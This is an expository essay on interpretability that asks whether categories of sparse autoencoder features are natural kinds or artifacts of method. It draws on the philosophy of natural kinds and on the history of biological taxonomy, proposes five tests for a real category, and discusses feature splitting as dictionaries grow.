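# Are Categories of Sparse Autoencoder Features Natural Kinds or Artifacts of Method?

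## What sparse autoencoder features are and how they are sorted

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to read the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. A language model takes in text as tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks) and predicts the next token. At every layer, it computes a long vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. An SAE rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Many of those entries have a trigger that a person can recognise, such as mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, titles like "Mr" and "Dr", or questions.

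The largest SAE dictionaries hold tens of millions of features, too many to read one by one, so researchers sort them into categories such as token-level, contextual and abstract, and report how many fall into each. A category may be a natural kind, meaning a grouping that reflects how the network is organised, or it may be an artifact of the SAE's dictionary size, sparsity rule, random initialisation, training text or training objective.

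### Neurons and superposition

A single neuron, which is one number in a layer's activation, is often a poor unit for interpreting a network because it can respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

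The leading explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) worked out on very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. A 500-dimensional space can hold only 500 directions at exact right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. Because nearly perpendicular directions overlap slightly, one active property makes others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most properties are absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to squeeze five properties into two dimensions. When the properties were frequently present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When they were rare, it began to store extra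 ones, in directions that were not all at right angles.

The blog post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed in neurons, from superposition, which is one explanation of it. Bricken and colleagues give a case where that explanation fails. Suppose one on-off neuron must represent four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favour the polysemantic neuron, even though nothing is in superposition.

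Here, a feature is a property of the input that the network is presumed to represent. Elhage and colleagues found the notion hard to define and considered three working definitions without committing to any. A latent is one entry in an SAE's dictionary, and so a candidate for a feature. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, which makes it easy to assume without evidence that a latent corresponds to a property the network represents.

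### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two steps. Write x for an activation. The encoder gives each latent i a strength, and the decoder adds the latents up again:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction that latent i detects, dᵢ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction x̂, and bᵢ and c are constants that training sets. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. The dictionary has many more latents than x has numbers. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the average over tokens of

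‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The left-hand term measures the reconstruction error. The other is an L1 penalty on total activity, weighted by λ. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise the SAE could avoid the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction to compensate. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token (researchers call this average L0), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens.

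Neither term of the loss mentions meaning. The latents make sense to a reader, where they do, as a by-product of rebuilding activations cheaply, and a different notion of "cheap" can yield different latents. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, list fourteen designs. Four sparsity rules matter for what follows:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty charges for total activity, so training drives weak strengths to zero.
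- TopK keeps the K largest strengths on each token and sets all others to zero.
- BatchTopK keeps the nK largest strengths across a batch of n inputs, so one token may use more than K latents and another fewer.
- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and sets any strength below it to zero.

### How latents get their labels

A newly trained latent has only an index number and two directions. To find out what it responds to, researchers run a large body of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent is most active, and look for what they share. For all but small dictionaries, a second language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "references to specific tech products and their features", a label from Google's Gemma 2 2B that *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces. Shu and colleagues also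 describe labelling a latent by listing the words whose output vectors align best with its decoder direction. The two methods can disagree because the first describes what activates a latent and the second describes what it promotes.

A detection score tests such a label. A judge model sees the label together with passages, some of which activate the latent, and has to tell which ones do. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each latent of a dictionary with about 32,000 latents. Scores run from 0 to 1. The average was 0.72, and a quarter of the labels scored below 0.62. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, use four active and four inactive passages and combine the fraction of active ones that the label catches, r⁺, with the fraction of inactive ones that it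 rejects, r⁻:

score = 2r⁺r⁻ / (r⁺ + r⁻)

A label that fits all four active passages but rules out only two of the inactive ones scores 0.67. A label like "English text" scores zero because it fits every passage.

Labelling a latent from its top passages has a weakness, because those passages show the latent at its most specific. Templeton and colleagues found that their Golden Gate Bridge latent also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, and that a transit infrastructure latent fires weakly on mechanics' instructions about which through-holes to use. They had more trouble measuring how reliably a latent fires when its supposed subject comes up. The wording of the labelling prompt also matters. Wang and colleagues instruct their labelling model to describe a topic, style or discourse function and not to search for a trigger token. This is reasonable for an SAE that processes whole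 passages, but it makes a token-level label unlikely whatever the latent does. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a good score establishes that the description predicts when the latent is active, but leaves open what the latent does in the model's computation.

### Matching two dictionaries

If a latent corresponds to something in the network, one might expect a second SAE to find it too. Latents come in no particular order, so a comparison has to pair them first. The usual measure is the cosine similarity of their directions, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Suppose dictionaries A and B have three latents each, with these similarities:

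| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. A1 and A2 both match B1, with similarities of 0.95 and 0.80, and A3 matches B3 at 0.75. All three similarities exceed the customary threshold of 0.7, so every latent in A counts as shared, although B2 has no partner. Matching from B to A instead gives only two shared latents out of three, because B2's nearest neighbour is A2, with a similarity of 0.60.

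In one-to-one matching, each latent can be used only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, which here is A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3, with a total of 2.30. The next-best pairing matches A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a total of 1.85. The similarity between A2 and B2 is below 0.7, so two of the three latents are shared, a "shared feature ratio" of 0.67 in the terminology of *FaithfulSAE* (2025). Paulo and Belrose call an unmatched latent like A2 an orphan. It is less clear whether B really lacks A2, because B1 is close to both A1 and A2 and may be one broad latent where A has two narrow ones, a pattern known as feature splitting.

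The choice of method has mattered little in practice. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matched latents either way. They count a latent as shared only if it has the same partner when they match encoder directions and when they match decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 both times. Both conditions are needed because the two matchings can give the same partner even when the similarities are only moderate, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows.

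The exact threshold is a convention. Two directions with a cosine of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart, which is much closer than chance, since the expected value for random directions in a space of some two thousand dimensions is below 0.02. Paulo and Belrose also found that similarities fall into a high group and a low group, so a cut somewhere between them is not arbitrary. Labels tend to match when similarity is high and differ when it is low. In a pair at 0.97, both labels described adverbs of frequency such as "often". In a pair at 0.10, one label described abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations and the other described single characters inside longer words.

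### Token-level, contextual and abstract

Once latents have labels, they can go into bins. The scheme used from here on has three.

A token-level latent fires on particular tokens or word forms, mostly regardless of context. One such latent, from the dictionary in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026), fires on "Mr", "Ms" and "Dr" and on the full stop after such a title.

Whether a contextual latent fires depends on the token's surroundings or its role in the sentence. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes one that fires on a repeated token if "board" followed that token the first time. For example, it fires on the second "black" in a text after "blackboard" has appeared, but would not fire on the same word elsewhere.

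An abstract latent activates on an idea even when the wording changes. Templeton and colleagues found latents that respond both to code with security holes and to general discussion of security holes.

Versions of this scheme are widely used, and each divides features differently. Zeng and colleagues use four classes: word families, concepts expressed in different words, contextual or discourse patterns, and a remainder of punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments and noise. Kissane and colleagues found three recurring families in attention layers: induction, as in the "board" example; local context, such as being inside a question; and high-level context, such as a text about pets. They did not expect the list to be complete. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes low-level latents, which respond to a word in one of its senses, from high-level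 latents, which respond to a sentence pattern. Wang and colleagues show a judge ten strongly activating passages and use three grades. Grade 0 means that no rule covers at least six of the passages, grade 1 that a surface rule alone explains at least eight, and grade 2 that a semantic or functional concept is the best explanation for at least six.

These schemes differ enough to classify the same latent differently. A latent for the pattern "more X than Y" is high-level in the RouteSAE scheme and contextual for Zeng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues count local syntax as a surface rule, so under their rubric this latent would probably get a 1. They also count named entities as surface, so a judge who saw ten passages containing the words "Golden Gate Bridge" should give the latent for the bridge a 1 too. But Templeton and colleagues found that the bridge latent also responds to pictures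 of the bridge, which a rule about spelling could not explain.

Such choices affect the reported percentages. Wang and colleagues put 17.2% of 1,000 randomly drawn latents from an ordinary BatchTopK SAE in their top grade. Human annotators put 50 of 100 latents from Zeng and colleagues' dictionary into the two classes closest to that grade, concepts and contextual patterns. The two studies also used different language models and SAEs, so the gap does not measure the effect of the rubrics, though the difference in rubrics alone would be enough to produce a gap.

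Even within one scheme it is hard to say how firmly the classes hold. Zeng and colleagues had people and OpenAI's GPT-4o classify the same 100 latents:

| Class | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Word family | 31% | 33% |
| Concept across words | 42% | 38% |
| Contextual or discourse | 8% | 6% |
| Token-level, syntactic or noise | 19% | 23% |

Zeng and colleagues take the closeness of the column totals as evidence that GPT-4o is a reliable substitute, but totals can match even when individual classifications differ. At least six of the 100 latents must have received different classes, and the totals are consistent with all 100 differing. The classes need the same latent-by-latent comparison that Zeng and colleagues made for their separate 1-to-5 rating of how clear each latent's pattern is, where 91% of the ratings were identical.

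### A catalogue or one decomposition among many

Researchers disagree about what an SAE delivers, and this disagreement underlies the sorting of features. Many have hoped for a catalogue. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues' ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might allow checks on safety properties, such as that a model will never lie. Such a catalogue presupposes that there is one correct list of features.

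In 2024, Lewis Smith, a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, called the assumption the strong feature hypothesis and argued against it. The hypothesis is that a network represents everything it works with as directions in activation space, and that each such direction stands for one thing a person could understand in isolation. If both parts hold, a large enough dictionary completely describes the network. Smith accepts that a weaker claim is well supported, namely that networks represent many things as directions, but denies that it implies the strong hypothesis.

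Some of Smith's reasons concern concepts. It is unclear whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of breeds, so it is also unclear how many latents a correct list would give it. Other reasons concern computation. A direction might serve as a counter in an internal procedure, which is a specific function but has no meaning in terms of the input text. A chess program may select a move because of a search 200 moves deep, without storing the reasons anywhere that a dictionary could recover them. A bigger dictionary does not obviously help, since in the limit an SAE could devote one latent to every data point.

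Others have not claimed that SAEs catalogue a model's real features. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic on whether features are real constituents of a model or "just a convenient post-hoc description", though they thought the recurrence of similar features in different models was evidence that they are real. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random starting points overlap only in part, and they regard the result of a training run as a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Joshi and colleagues argue that a trained SAE supplies one sparse set of directions that reconstructs the activations well, which does not show that the set is unique. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues do show that superposition can literally occur in a network, but the experimenters had supplied the features and knew what to look for.

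Whether features are real involves several questions, which an example of Smith's helps to separate. In it, a network represents coloured shapes by adding a direction for the colour (red, blue or green) to a direction for the shape (circle, triangle or square). One SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might learn nine, one for each combination. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly.

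Taken individually, the "red triangle" latent is not a real feature unless some later layer uses the combination as such, because the network stores colour and shape separately by construction. As a group, or as the subspace they span, the latents in each dictionary do pick out something real, since the six in the smaller dictionary and the nine in the larger one describe the same activations in the same few dimensions. Counting latents still can't establish whether "attribute" and "combination" are real categories of feature, because the same network yields only attributes with the smaller dictionary and only combinations with the larger one.

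## Tests for a real category from philosophy and biological classification

If counting latents cannot establish whether a category is real, we need another test. Philosophers discuss the general problem under the heading of natural kinds. Biologists faced a similar problem in the 1960s, when some of them tried to use computers to determine which organisms belong together.

Broadly, a natural kind is a grouping that reflects how the world is divided and not only the classifier's interests or tools. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives "footwear under $100", which reflects a shopper's budget, as an example of an artificial kind. The members of a natural kind can themselves be artificial. The article counts synthetic chemical elements among the candidates, although they exist only because someone made them in a laboratory. Latents likewise exist only because someone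 trained an SAE, but that does not count against their categories being natural kinds.

### Essences and similarity

Essentialists set the strictest standard. They hold that the members of a kind share an essence, a property that every member has and nothing else does, and that this essence explains the other properties the members have in common. Gold, for example, is whatever has 79 protons in its nucleus, and this atomic structure accounts for its colour and malleability. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a metal with a different atomic number would not be gold, even if it looked exactly like gold. Some essentialists also require a clean gap between neighbouring kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) explains. Chlorine and argon meet this requirement because chlorine has 17 protons, argon has 18, and no atom has a number in between.

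Biological species are the main difficulty for essentialism. Tigers vary, their descendants may vary more, and biologists have found no intrinsic property that all tigers and only tigers have. An essentialist can conclude that species are not natural kinds, but would then have to exclude cells, diseases and many other categories that scientists study successfully. Categories of SAE features would almost certainly fail the essentialist test too. Wang and colleagues set their threshold for a surface rule at eight passages out of ten, and nobody supposes that features divide naturally at that point. Failing the test is only weak evidence that the categories are artifacts, because tigers also fail it.

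The philosopher W. V. Quine developed his account of kinds from a puzzle about prediction. Nelson Goodman had invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone observes them before a certain date, say 2050, and blue if nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the second claim implies that an emerald first dug up in 2051 will be blue. Philosophers call a term like "green" projectible, because its past instances support predictions about new ones. Quine proposed in 1969 that projectible terms pick out kinds, and that kinds are sets of similar things. In his account, people start with an inborn sense of similarity that natural selection has tuned to the world, and science then corrects it. For instance, people see things of the same colour as deeply alike, until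 science shows that sharing a colour doesn't make them so.

The usual objection is that this treats too many groups as kinds. Quine was willing to count all positively charged things as a kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a uranium nucleus belongs in the same kind as a balloon rubbed on a jumper. John Stuart Mill made a similar point in the nineteenth century. He noted that white things share little besides their whiteness and what follows from it, whereas chemists kept discovering new properties that all sulphur shares. Quine also conceded that similarity is as hard to define as kind.

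Projectibility nonetheless remains part of most later accounts. Valero goes furthest in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, identifying a kind's naturalness only with its degree of projectibility.

Goodman's puzzle also arises when researchers label latents. Suppose the twenty passages that most activate a latent all contain "Mr" or "Dr". The label "titles before names" fits them, but so does "titles before names in these twenty passages, and anything at all elsewhere". Researchers can distinguish the two only by testing them on new passages, as a detection score does. But a detection score tests one label at a time, not a whole category of latents. The category "contextual" is projectible only if knowing that a latent is contextual helps predict something researchers did not use to sort the latents, such as how the model's output changes when they switch the latent off.

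### Clusters with and without a mechanism

Richard Boyd developed his theory of homeostatic property clusters from the late 1980s in response to essentialism's trouble with biology. He defines a kind as a group whose members share a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism. No single property is required. Dogs typically have four legs, two eyes and one mouth, but a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. Common ancestry, similar development and similar surroundings keep the cluster intact. Boyd calls such mechanisms homeostatic because they work against departures from the cluster. For example, people taller than 2.5 metres remain rare partly because the disorders that produce such height also cause serious illness and reduce the chance of having children.

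Ereshefsky and Reydon (2015), in *Scientific kinds*, describe Boyd's theory as close to the received view in the philosophy of science but argue that it is too narrow. It identifies kinds by similarities among their members, but the members of many kinds also differ in characteristic ways. Male and female ducks differ in regular ways, and a caterpillar looks nothing like the butterfly it becomes. Boyd suggested adding conditional properties to the cluster, of the form "if male, then P". Critics replied that no biological mechanism supports the claim that a female duck would have a green head if it were male.

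Hepatocytes, the cells that make up most of the liver, should form a kind because the same kind of mechanism maintains their properties. But the mechanism in one person's liver is physically separate from the mechanism in another's, so we need a reason to count the two mechanisms as the same kind. Carl Craver pointed out that this starts a regress, because an account of kinds now needs an account of kinds of mechanism. He also argued that human conventions help decide where one mechanism ends and the next begins.

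Slater (2014), in *Natural Kindness*, adds that a homeostatic mechanism is neither sufficient nor necessary for a kind. A thermostat is such a mechanism, but a guest room with unreliable wiring will still have an unpredictable temperature. The fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* look almost identical although they do not interbreed. Their resemblance may persist without a mechanism, because they inherited the same traits and nothing has disturbed them since.

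Slater therefore drops the mechanism and keeps what it was supposed to provide, which is stability. He compares a cluster of properties to a clique of five friends. Anyone who spots three of them at the mall can bet that the other two are nearby, whatever brings them together. In symbols, let φ be a cluster of properties P, Q, R, S and T, and let φ₁, φ₂ and so on be smaller selections from it, such as P, Q and R. The cluster has what Slater calls cliquish stability if, for many such selections and for anything x,

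■(([φ₁]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ ([φ₂]x ⇒ [φ]x) ∧ …)

The arrow means that having the selection makes x likely to have the cluster as a whole, where having the cluster means having many of its properties. The square means that these connections are robust, so they would still hold in somewhat different circumstances. The formula does not require x to keep its properties for long, so the friends may leave the mall after ten minutes, as long as they tend to leave together.

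For Slater, how probable and robust the connections must be depends on the science in question. A species that natural selection is slowly pulling apart can be stable enough for medicine or conservation but not for studying evolution over long periods. Lee, in *Stable Property Cluster Theory Defended and Refined*, prefers Slater's account to Boyd's but accepts that it must be revised to handle enantiomers, pairs of molecules that are mirror images of each other. Lemeire, in *The causal structure of natural kinds*, argues that stable clusters explain why kinds are projectible but account for only part of their usefulness to science.

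Slater's version is easier to apply to SAE categories because researchers often do not know what mechanism produces a latent's behaviour, but an artifact could also satisfy it. In Smith's example of coloured shapes, the properties of a "red triangle" latent would occur together on any text or image if the dictionary had nine latents, but not if it had six. Stability is therefore evidence that a category is not an artifact only if it holds when researchers change the SAE as well as its input.

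### Kinds relative to an aim

Ereshefsky and Reydon's own proposal begins with what scientists do when they classify. A classificatory program, in their terminology, has rules for sorting things, an aim that justifies those rules, and the classification that results. It picks out natural kinds if it meets three conditions:

- The sorting rules serve the aim.
- The rules or the aim are open to empirical test.
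- The program is not losing ground to a rival that yields more, and more successful, classifications.

Ereshefsky and Reydon's main example is the standard way of defining species of microbes. Taxonomists first build a family tree from a genetic marker that is widespread and stable. They then measure how well the DNA of two organisms binds together, and normally treat 70% similarity as the threshold for a species. Finally, they compare as many observable characters as they can. The 70% threshold is where genetic and observable similarity tend to coincide, and no theory singles it out. The program aims only to find stable groups that are easy to identify, and its rules produce such groups. Ereshefsky and Reydon therefore count the groups as natural kinds, although the program involves no claim about mechanisms. Similarly, no theory singles out the customary cosine threshold of 0.7 for matching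 latents.

A scheme for sorting features could pass the condition about rivals just because nobody had tried an alternative. Ereshefsky and Reydon take this condition from the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists need not abandon even a stagnant research program until a better one appears. The first condition is also easy to meet if the aims are modest. Someone who wants only stable and recognisable categories of latents could meet it with categories that exist only in SAEs.

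Franklin-Hall (2015), in *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, tries to make natural kinds less dependent on any one inquirer. The argument starts from the fact that scientists' priorities influence their categories. If early chemists had cared more about reaction speeds, for instance, they might have classified elements by atomic weight as well as atomic number. But if natural kinds were simply the categories that serve the classifier's aims, a person whose only aim was to pick out three ceiling fans and a particular geranium would make those four objects a natural kind.

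To avoid this, Franklin-Hall requires that a category also serve most "neighbouring agents", inquirers whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from those of actual scientists. The category is then a bottleneck through which many different inquiries pass. Neurons, cells that respond to neurotransmitters by releasing more of them, qualify because they help explain many behaviours in many animals. Inquirers with other questions about animals would probably need the same category.

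Franklin-Hall grants that the people classifying set how far the neighbourhood extends, so the resulting kinds are only partly objective. This is a practical problem for SAEs. Two dictionaries that differ only in their sparsity rule are very close neighbours, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between an SAE and a method that does not assume sparsity.

John Dupré's promiscuous realism has the most generous standard. Dupré holds that there are countless legitimate ways to divide the world, many of which cut across each other. Florists count calla lilies and canna lilies as lilies, while botanists place both outside the genus *Lilium*, and neither classification is mistaken. The view is still realist because each grouping has to track properties its members really have, whereas a conventionalist denies that any classification reflects natural divisions.

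Ereshefsky and Reydon object that Dupré sometimes treats competing classifications as equals. He accepts a folk classification that groups whales with fish, but they argue that whales should be classified as mammals because the biologists' category belongs to a more successful program. For features, the useful part of Dupré's view is the caution that two rubrics that produce different categories may both track real properties of the latents, provided that each answers a stated question, since otherwise no result could count as a failure.

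### Numerical taxonomy

In the late 1950s, the microbiologist Peter Sneath wanted to know how many species there were in *Chromobacterium*, a poorly known group of soil and water bacteria. Sneath (1986) recalls in *This Week's Citation Classic* that he found very little logic in the taxonomic literature for answering such questions. The hardest question was how much weight to give each character. Sneath decided that all characters should count equally, because a character seems important only when it is correlated with many others. He and Robert Sokal went on to write the founding textbooks of numerical taxonomy, in which they promised "objective groupings" from a clustering algorithm applied to many equally weighted characters.

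Followers of this method called themselves pheneticists. They scored each organism on a long list of characters, computed the similarity of each pair, and used an algorithm to group the organisms into clusters and the clusters into larger ones. Researchers look for groups among latents in broadly the same way, with directions or labels in place of characters.

Even when every trait has equal weight, a taxonomist must still choose a coefficient for measuring similarity, and that choice can change which organisms are grouped together. For example, a taxonomist might score three organisms on ten equally weighted traits. Organism A has traits 1, 2 and 3, B has only trait 1, and C has traits 1 to 6. The simple matching coefficient is the share of traits on which two organisms agree, including traits that both lack. A and B agree on eight of the ten traits, for a score of 0.8, and A and C agree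 on seven, for a score of 0.7. The Jaccard coefficient ignores traits that both organisms lack and divides the number they share by the number that at least one of them has. It gives A and B a score of 1/3 and A and C a score of 1/2. A is therefore closer to B by simple matching and closer to C by Jaccard.

The groups also depend on the clustering algorithm. For example, single linkage and complete linkage give different results when they sort four animals with body lengths of 10, 20, 31 and 43 millimetres into two clusters. Both first join the closest pair, 10 and 20. Single linkage measures the distance between clusters by their nearest members, so the 31-millimetre animal is 11 millimetres from the pair and 12 from the largest animal. It joins the pair, leaving the largest animal alone. Complete linkage uses the farthest members, so the 31-millimetre animal is 21 millimetres from the pair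 but still 12 from the largest animal, and the result is two pairs. Both procedures are fully automatic, and neither misrepresents the lengths.

Choosing the list of characters also requires views about what matters in an organism, because organisms resemble each other in indefinitely many ways. A taxonomist who scores wing length, wing area and wing span, for example, in effect counts wings three times. Ereshefsky and Reydon regard numerical taxonomy as incoherent by their first condition because it aimed for a classification free of theory, yet no one could apply its sorting rule without theory.

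Taxonomists did have a way to check the results. If overall similarity is a real property of organisms, two separate lists of characters should lead to roughly the same classification. Taxonomists call this agreement congruence. Insects are well suited to the test because larva and adult share few visible features. Rohlf (1963) applied it to a genus of mosquitoes in *Congruence of larval and adult classifications in Aedes*. One way to measure congruence is to compute the similarity of every pair of species twice, once from the larvae and once from the adults, and correlate the two sets of numbers.

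Such classifications can disagree, as they do for the mosquito genus *Lutzia*. Taxonomists demoted it to a subdivision of *Culex* in 1932, then restored it in 2003, mainly because its larvae have special adaptations for hunting. Later analyses of anatomy have supported the separate genus, but analyses of DNA have not. A pheneticist can recommend pooling all the characters, but the result then depends on how many of each kind are included.

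### Homology, analogy and common descent

Cladism, the school that displaced numerical taxonomy, abandoned overall similarity. Cladists group organisms by common descent and recognise only clades, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. They therefore need to know which similarities are evidence of descent.

A feature shared by two organisms is a homology if they inherited it from a common ancestor, and an analogy if it arose independently in each lineage, usually because it serves the same function. Bat and bird wings are homologous as forelimbs, which both groups inherited from their common ancestor, but analogous as wings, because that ancestor could not fly.

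Even among homologies, cladists count only those that arose within the group in question. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, although they look more like lizards. The scaly skin and four walking legs that crocodiles and lizards have in common go back to an ancestor of all three, and birds have simply changed more. A classification that puts crocodiles and lizards together as reptiles and leaves out birds therefore matches their appearance but gets their descent wrong. Fish are not a clade either, because the descendants of the first fish include whales and people.

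Cladism won partly because its classifications can be right or wrong about the actual history of descent. Evidence that wasn't used to draw a family tree, such as a newly sequenced gene, can count for or against it. Classifications based on overall similarity had no comparable fact to be checked against. The textbook chapter *Cladistics* points out that cladism's results still depend on assumptions about how evolution works, for example that certain features are very unlikely to arise twice.

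Causal history can correct a classification based on appearance. Taxonomists had put the fruit flies *Drosophila persimilis* and *Drosophila pseudoobscura* in one species because they looked alike. They separated them after learning that the two groups do not interbreed and so evolve independently.

The cladists' solution cannot be applied directly to latents, because latents do not descend from one another. The closest equivalent to shared descent is a shared causal role. Two latents resemble homologous organs if the same parts of the network produce the activity they detect, and analogous organs if their labels match but different computations produce that activity. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so a feature that appears in two of them is an analogy in the biological sense, a shared response to similar training. Cladists discard analogies because they mislead about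 descent, but in this case an analogy can be evidence that training reliably produces the feature.

### Five tests

Taken together, these debates suggest five tests for a category of features, though none of the philosophers or taxonomists above proposes all five.

1. Recurrence: the category comes back when researchers repeat the procedure with incidental details changed, such as an SAE's random seed. Microbial taxonomists ask for this when they insist on stable and reproducible groups, and it is also part of what Slater means by stability.
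2. Agreement between methods: procedures that rest on different assumptions arrive at the same category. Franklin-Hall's bottlenecks generalise this requirement, and the comparison of larvae with adults puts it into practice.
3. Projectibility: membership in the category supports successful predictions about members and properties that nobody used in drawing it up. The test comes from Quine, and Boyd and Slater keep it.
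4. Shared mechanism: one causal process explains why the members have their common properties. Boyd's theory supplies the test, and the distinction between homology and analogy shows why resemblance alone cannot pass it.
5. Contrast with a control: the procedure does not return the same category from material that lacks the structure.

The control test has the loosest connection to any theory of kinds. It is closest to Ereshefsky and Reydon's condition that a program be testable, since a procedure that produces the same categories from any data has not tested a claim about the world. The practical reason for the test comes from numerical taxonomy. A clustering algorithm will build a complete tree from any table of traits, even one whose columns have each been shuffled so that traits occur together no more often than by chance. Researchers can tell whether the original tree reflects the organisms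 only by comparing it with a tree built from the shuffled table.

Essentialism would also require sharp boundaries, but the category of tigers lacks them, so that requirement is too strict for features. Dupré's view adds no test, but it implies that disagreement between two methods counts against a category only if both were meant to answer the same question.

Each test can apply to a single latent, to a group of latents or the subspace they span, or to a category. These levels need separate treatment, as the classification of microbes shows. The genetic tree places organisms into groups, but taxonomists need the 70% threshold to determine which groups are species and which are genera. A group can therefore be a real branch of the tree even though its rank as a species depends on a convention. Similarly, a latent could appear in every SAE trained on a network even if the category "contextual"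 depended entirely on the wording of a rubric.

### Why one test does not stand in for another

Recurrence is the easiest test to pass for a bad reason. In the early nineteenth century, William Macleay arranged the animal kingdom in a circle of five groups, each of which contained a circle of five smaller groups, and so on. A naturalist who follows this rule will find groups of five every time, even in a random list of animals, so the pattern recurs but fails the control test. SAE training also has built-in biases, such as favoring few active latents, that apply in every run, whatever the seed.

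Agreement between methods can come from a shared assumption. If an SAE with an L1 penalty and one with TopK both find the same category, the network may contain it, or the category may come from their shared assumption that activations are sums of a few directions.

A category can also support good predictions when its members have no common mechanism. Jaguars, rattlesnakes and storks have very different bodies and ways of hunting, but an ecologist can use the fact that they are all predators to predict what will happen to other animals if they disappear. Projectible categories can group the same animals differently. Franklin-Hall notes that patterns of tooth wear can be more alike between two species that live in the same place than within one of those species. Grouping animals by tooth wear may therefore predict their diet well, but the groups will not match a classification by species.

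A mechanism does not guarantee projectibility. Slater's example is a badly wired thermostat, which has a mechanism but doesn't let anyone predict the temperature. SAEs can also disagree about categories that pass the control test. In the example of coloured shapes, an SAE trained on random noise should recover neither colours and shapes nor their combinations, so "attribute" and "combination" would both pass. But which of them appears on real activations depends on dictionary size.

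Philosophers who write about interpretability have mostly asked the related question of what makes a good explanation of a network. Williams and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the field depends on concepts it has not clarified, and one of their examples is how to divide a network into parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They define the field as the search for explanations that are, among other things, causal, falsifiable and "ontic", meaning they refer to things that really exist in the network.

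The requirement that explanations be causal roughly matches the test of shared mechanism, and the requirement that they be falsifiable roughly matches the idea behind the control. The ontic condition is harder for an SAE to meet than accurate reconstruction. For example, the nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes would fail the ontic condition if no part of the network used the combinations.

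## How categories divide as the dictionary grows

Real dictionaries show a pattern similar to the one in the coloured-shapes thought experiment. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that when researchers train a larger SAE on the same activations, many broad latents are replaced by narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Splitting matters for the recurrence test because researchers choose the number of latents, and their choice doesn't change the network.

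### One latent becomes many

Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on their one-layer model. The smallest has one latent for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters and digits, and it seems to fire on every token of such a string. The middle dictionary has three base64 latents. One fires mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. The third responds to base64 strings that decode into readable text, though it looked like a mistake until the researchers noticed this pattern. The largest dictionary has many more base64 latents.

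These divisions are not arbitrary, since the split between the digit and letter latents matches a difference in the model's predictions. When a base64 token is a single digit, the next token is unlikely to be a digit, because the tokenizer would have merged the two. The digit latent promotes digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does. The researchers also had not set out to find encoded text.

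The same thing happens in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco latent in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. But the two larger dictionaries also contain a group of latents about earthquakes, and none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seems related to them. A larger dictionary therefore splits some existing latents into several and also adds latents for new topics.

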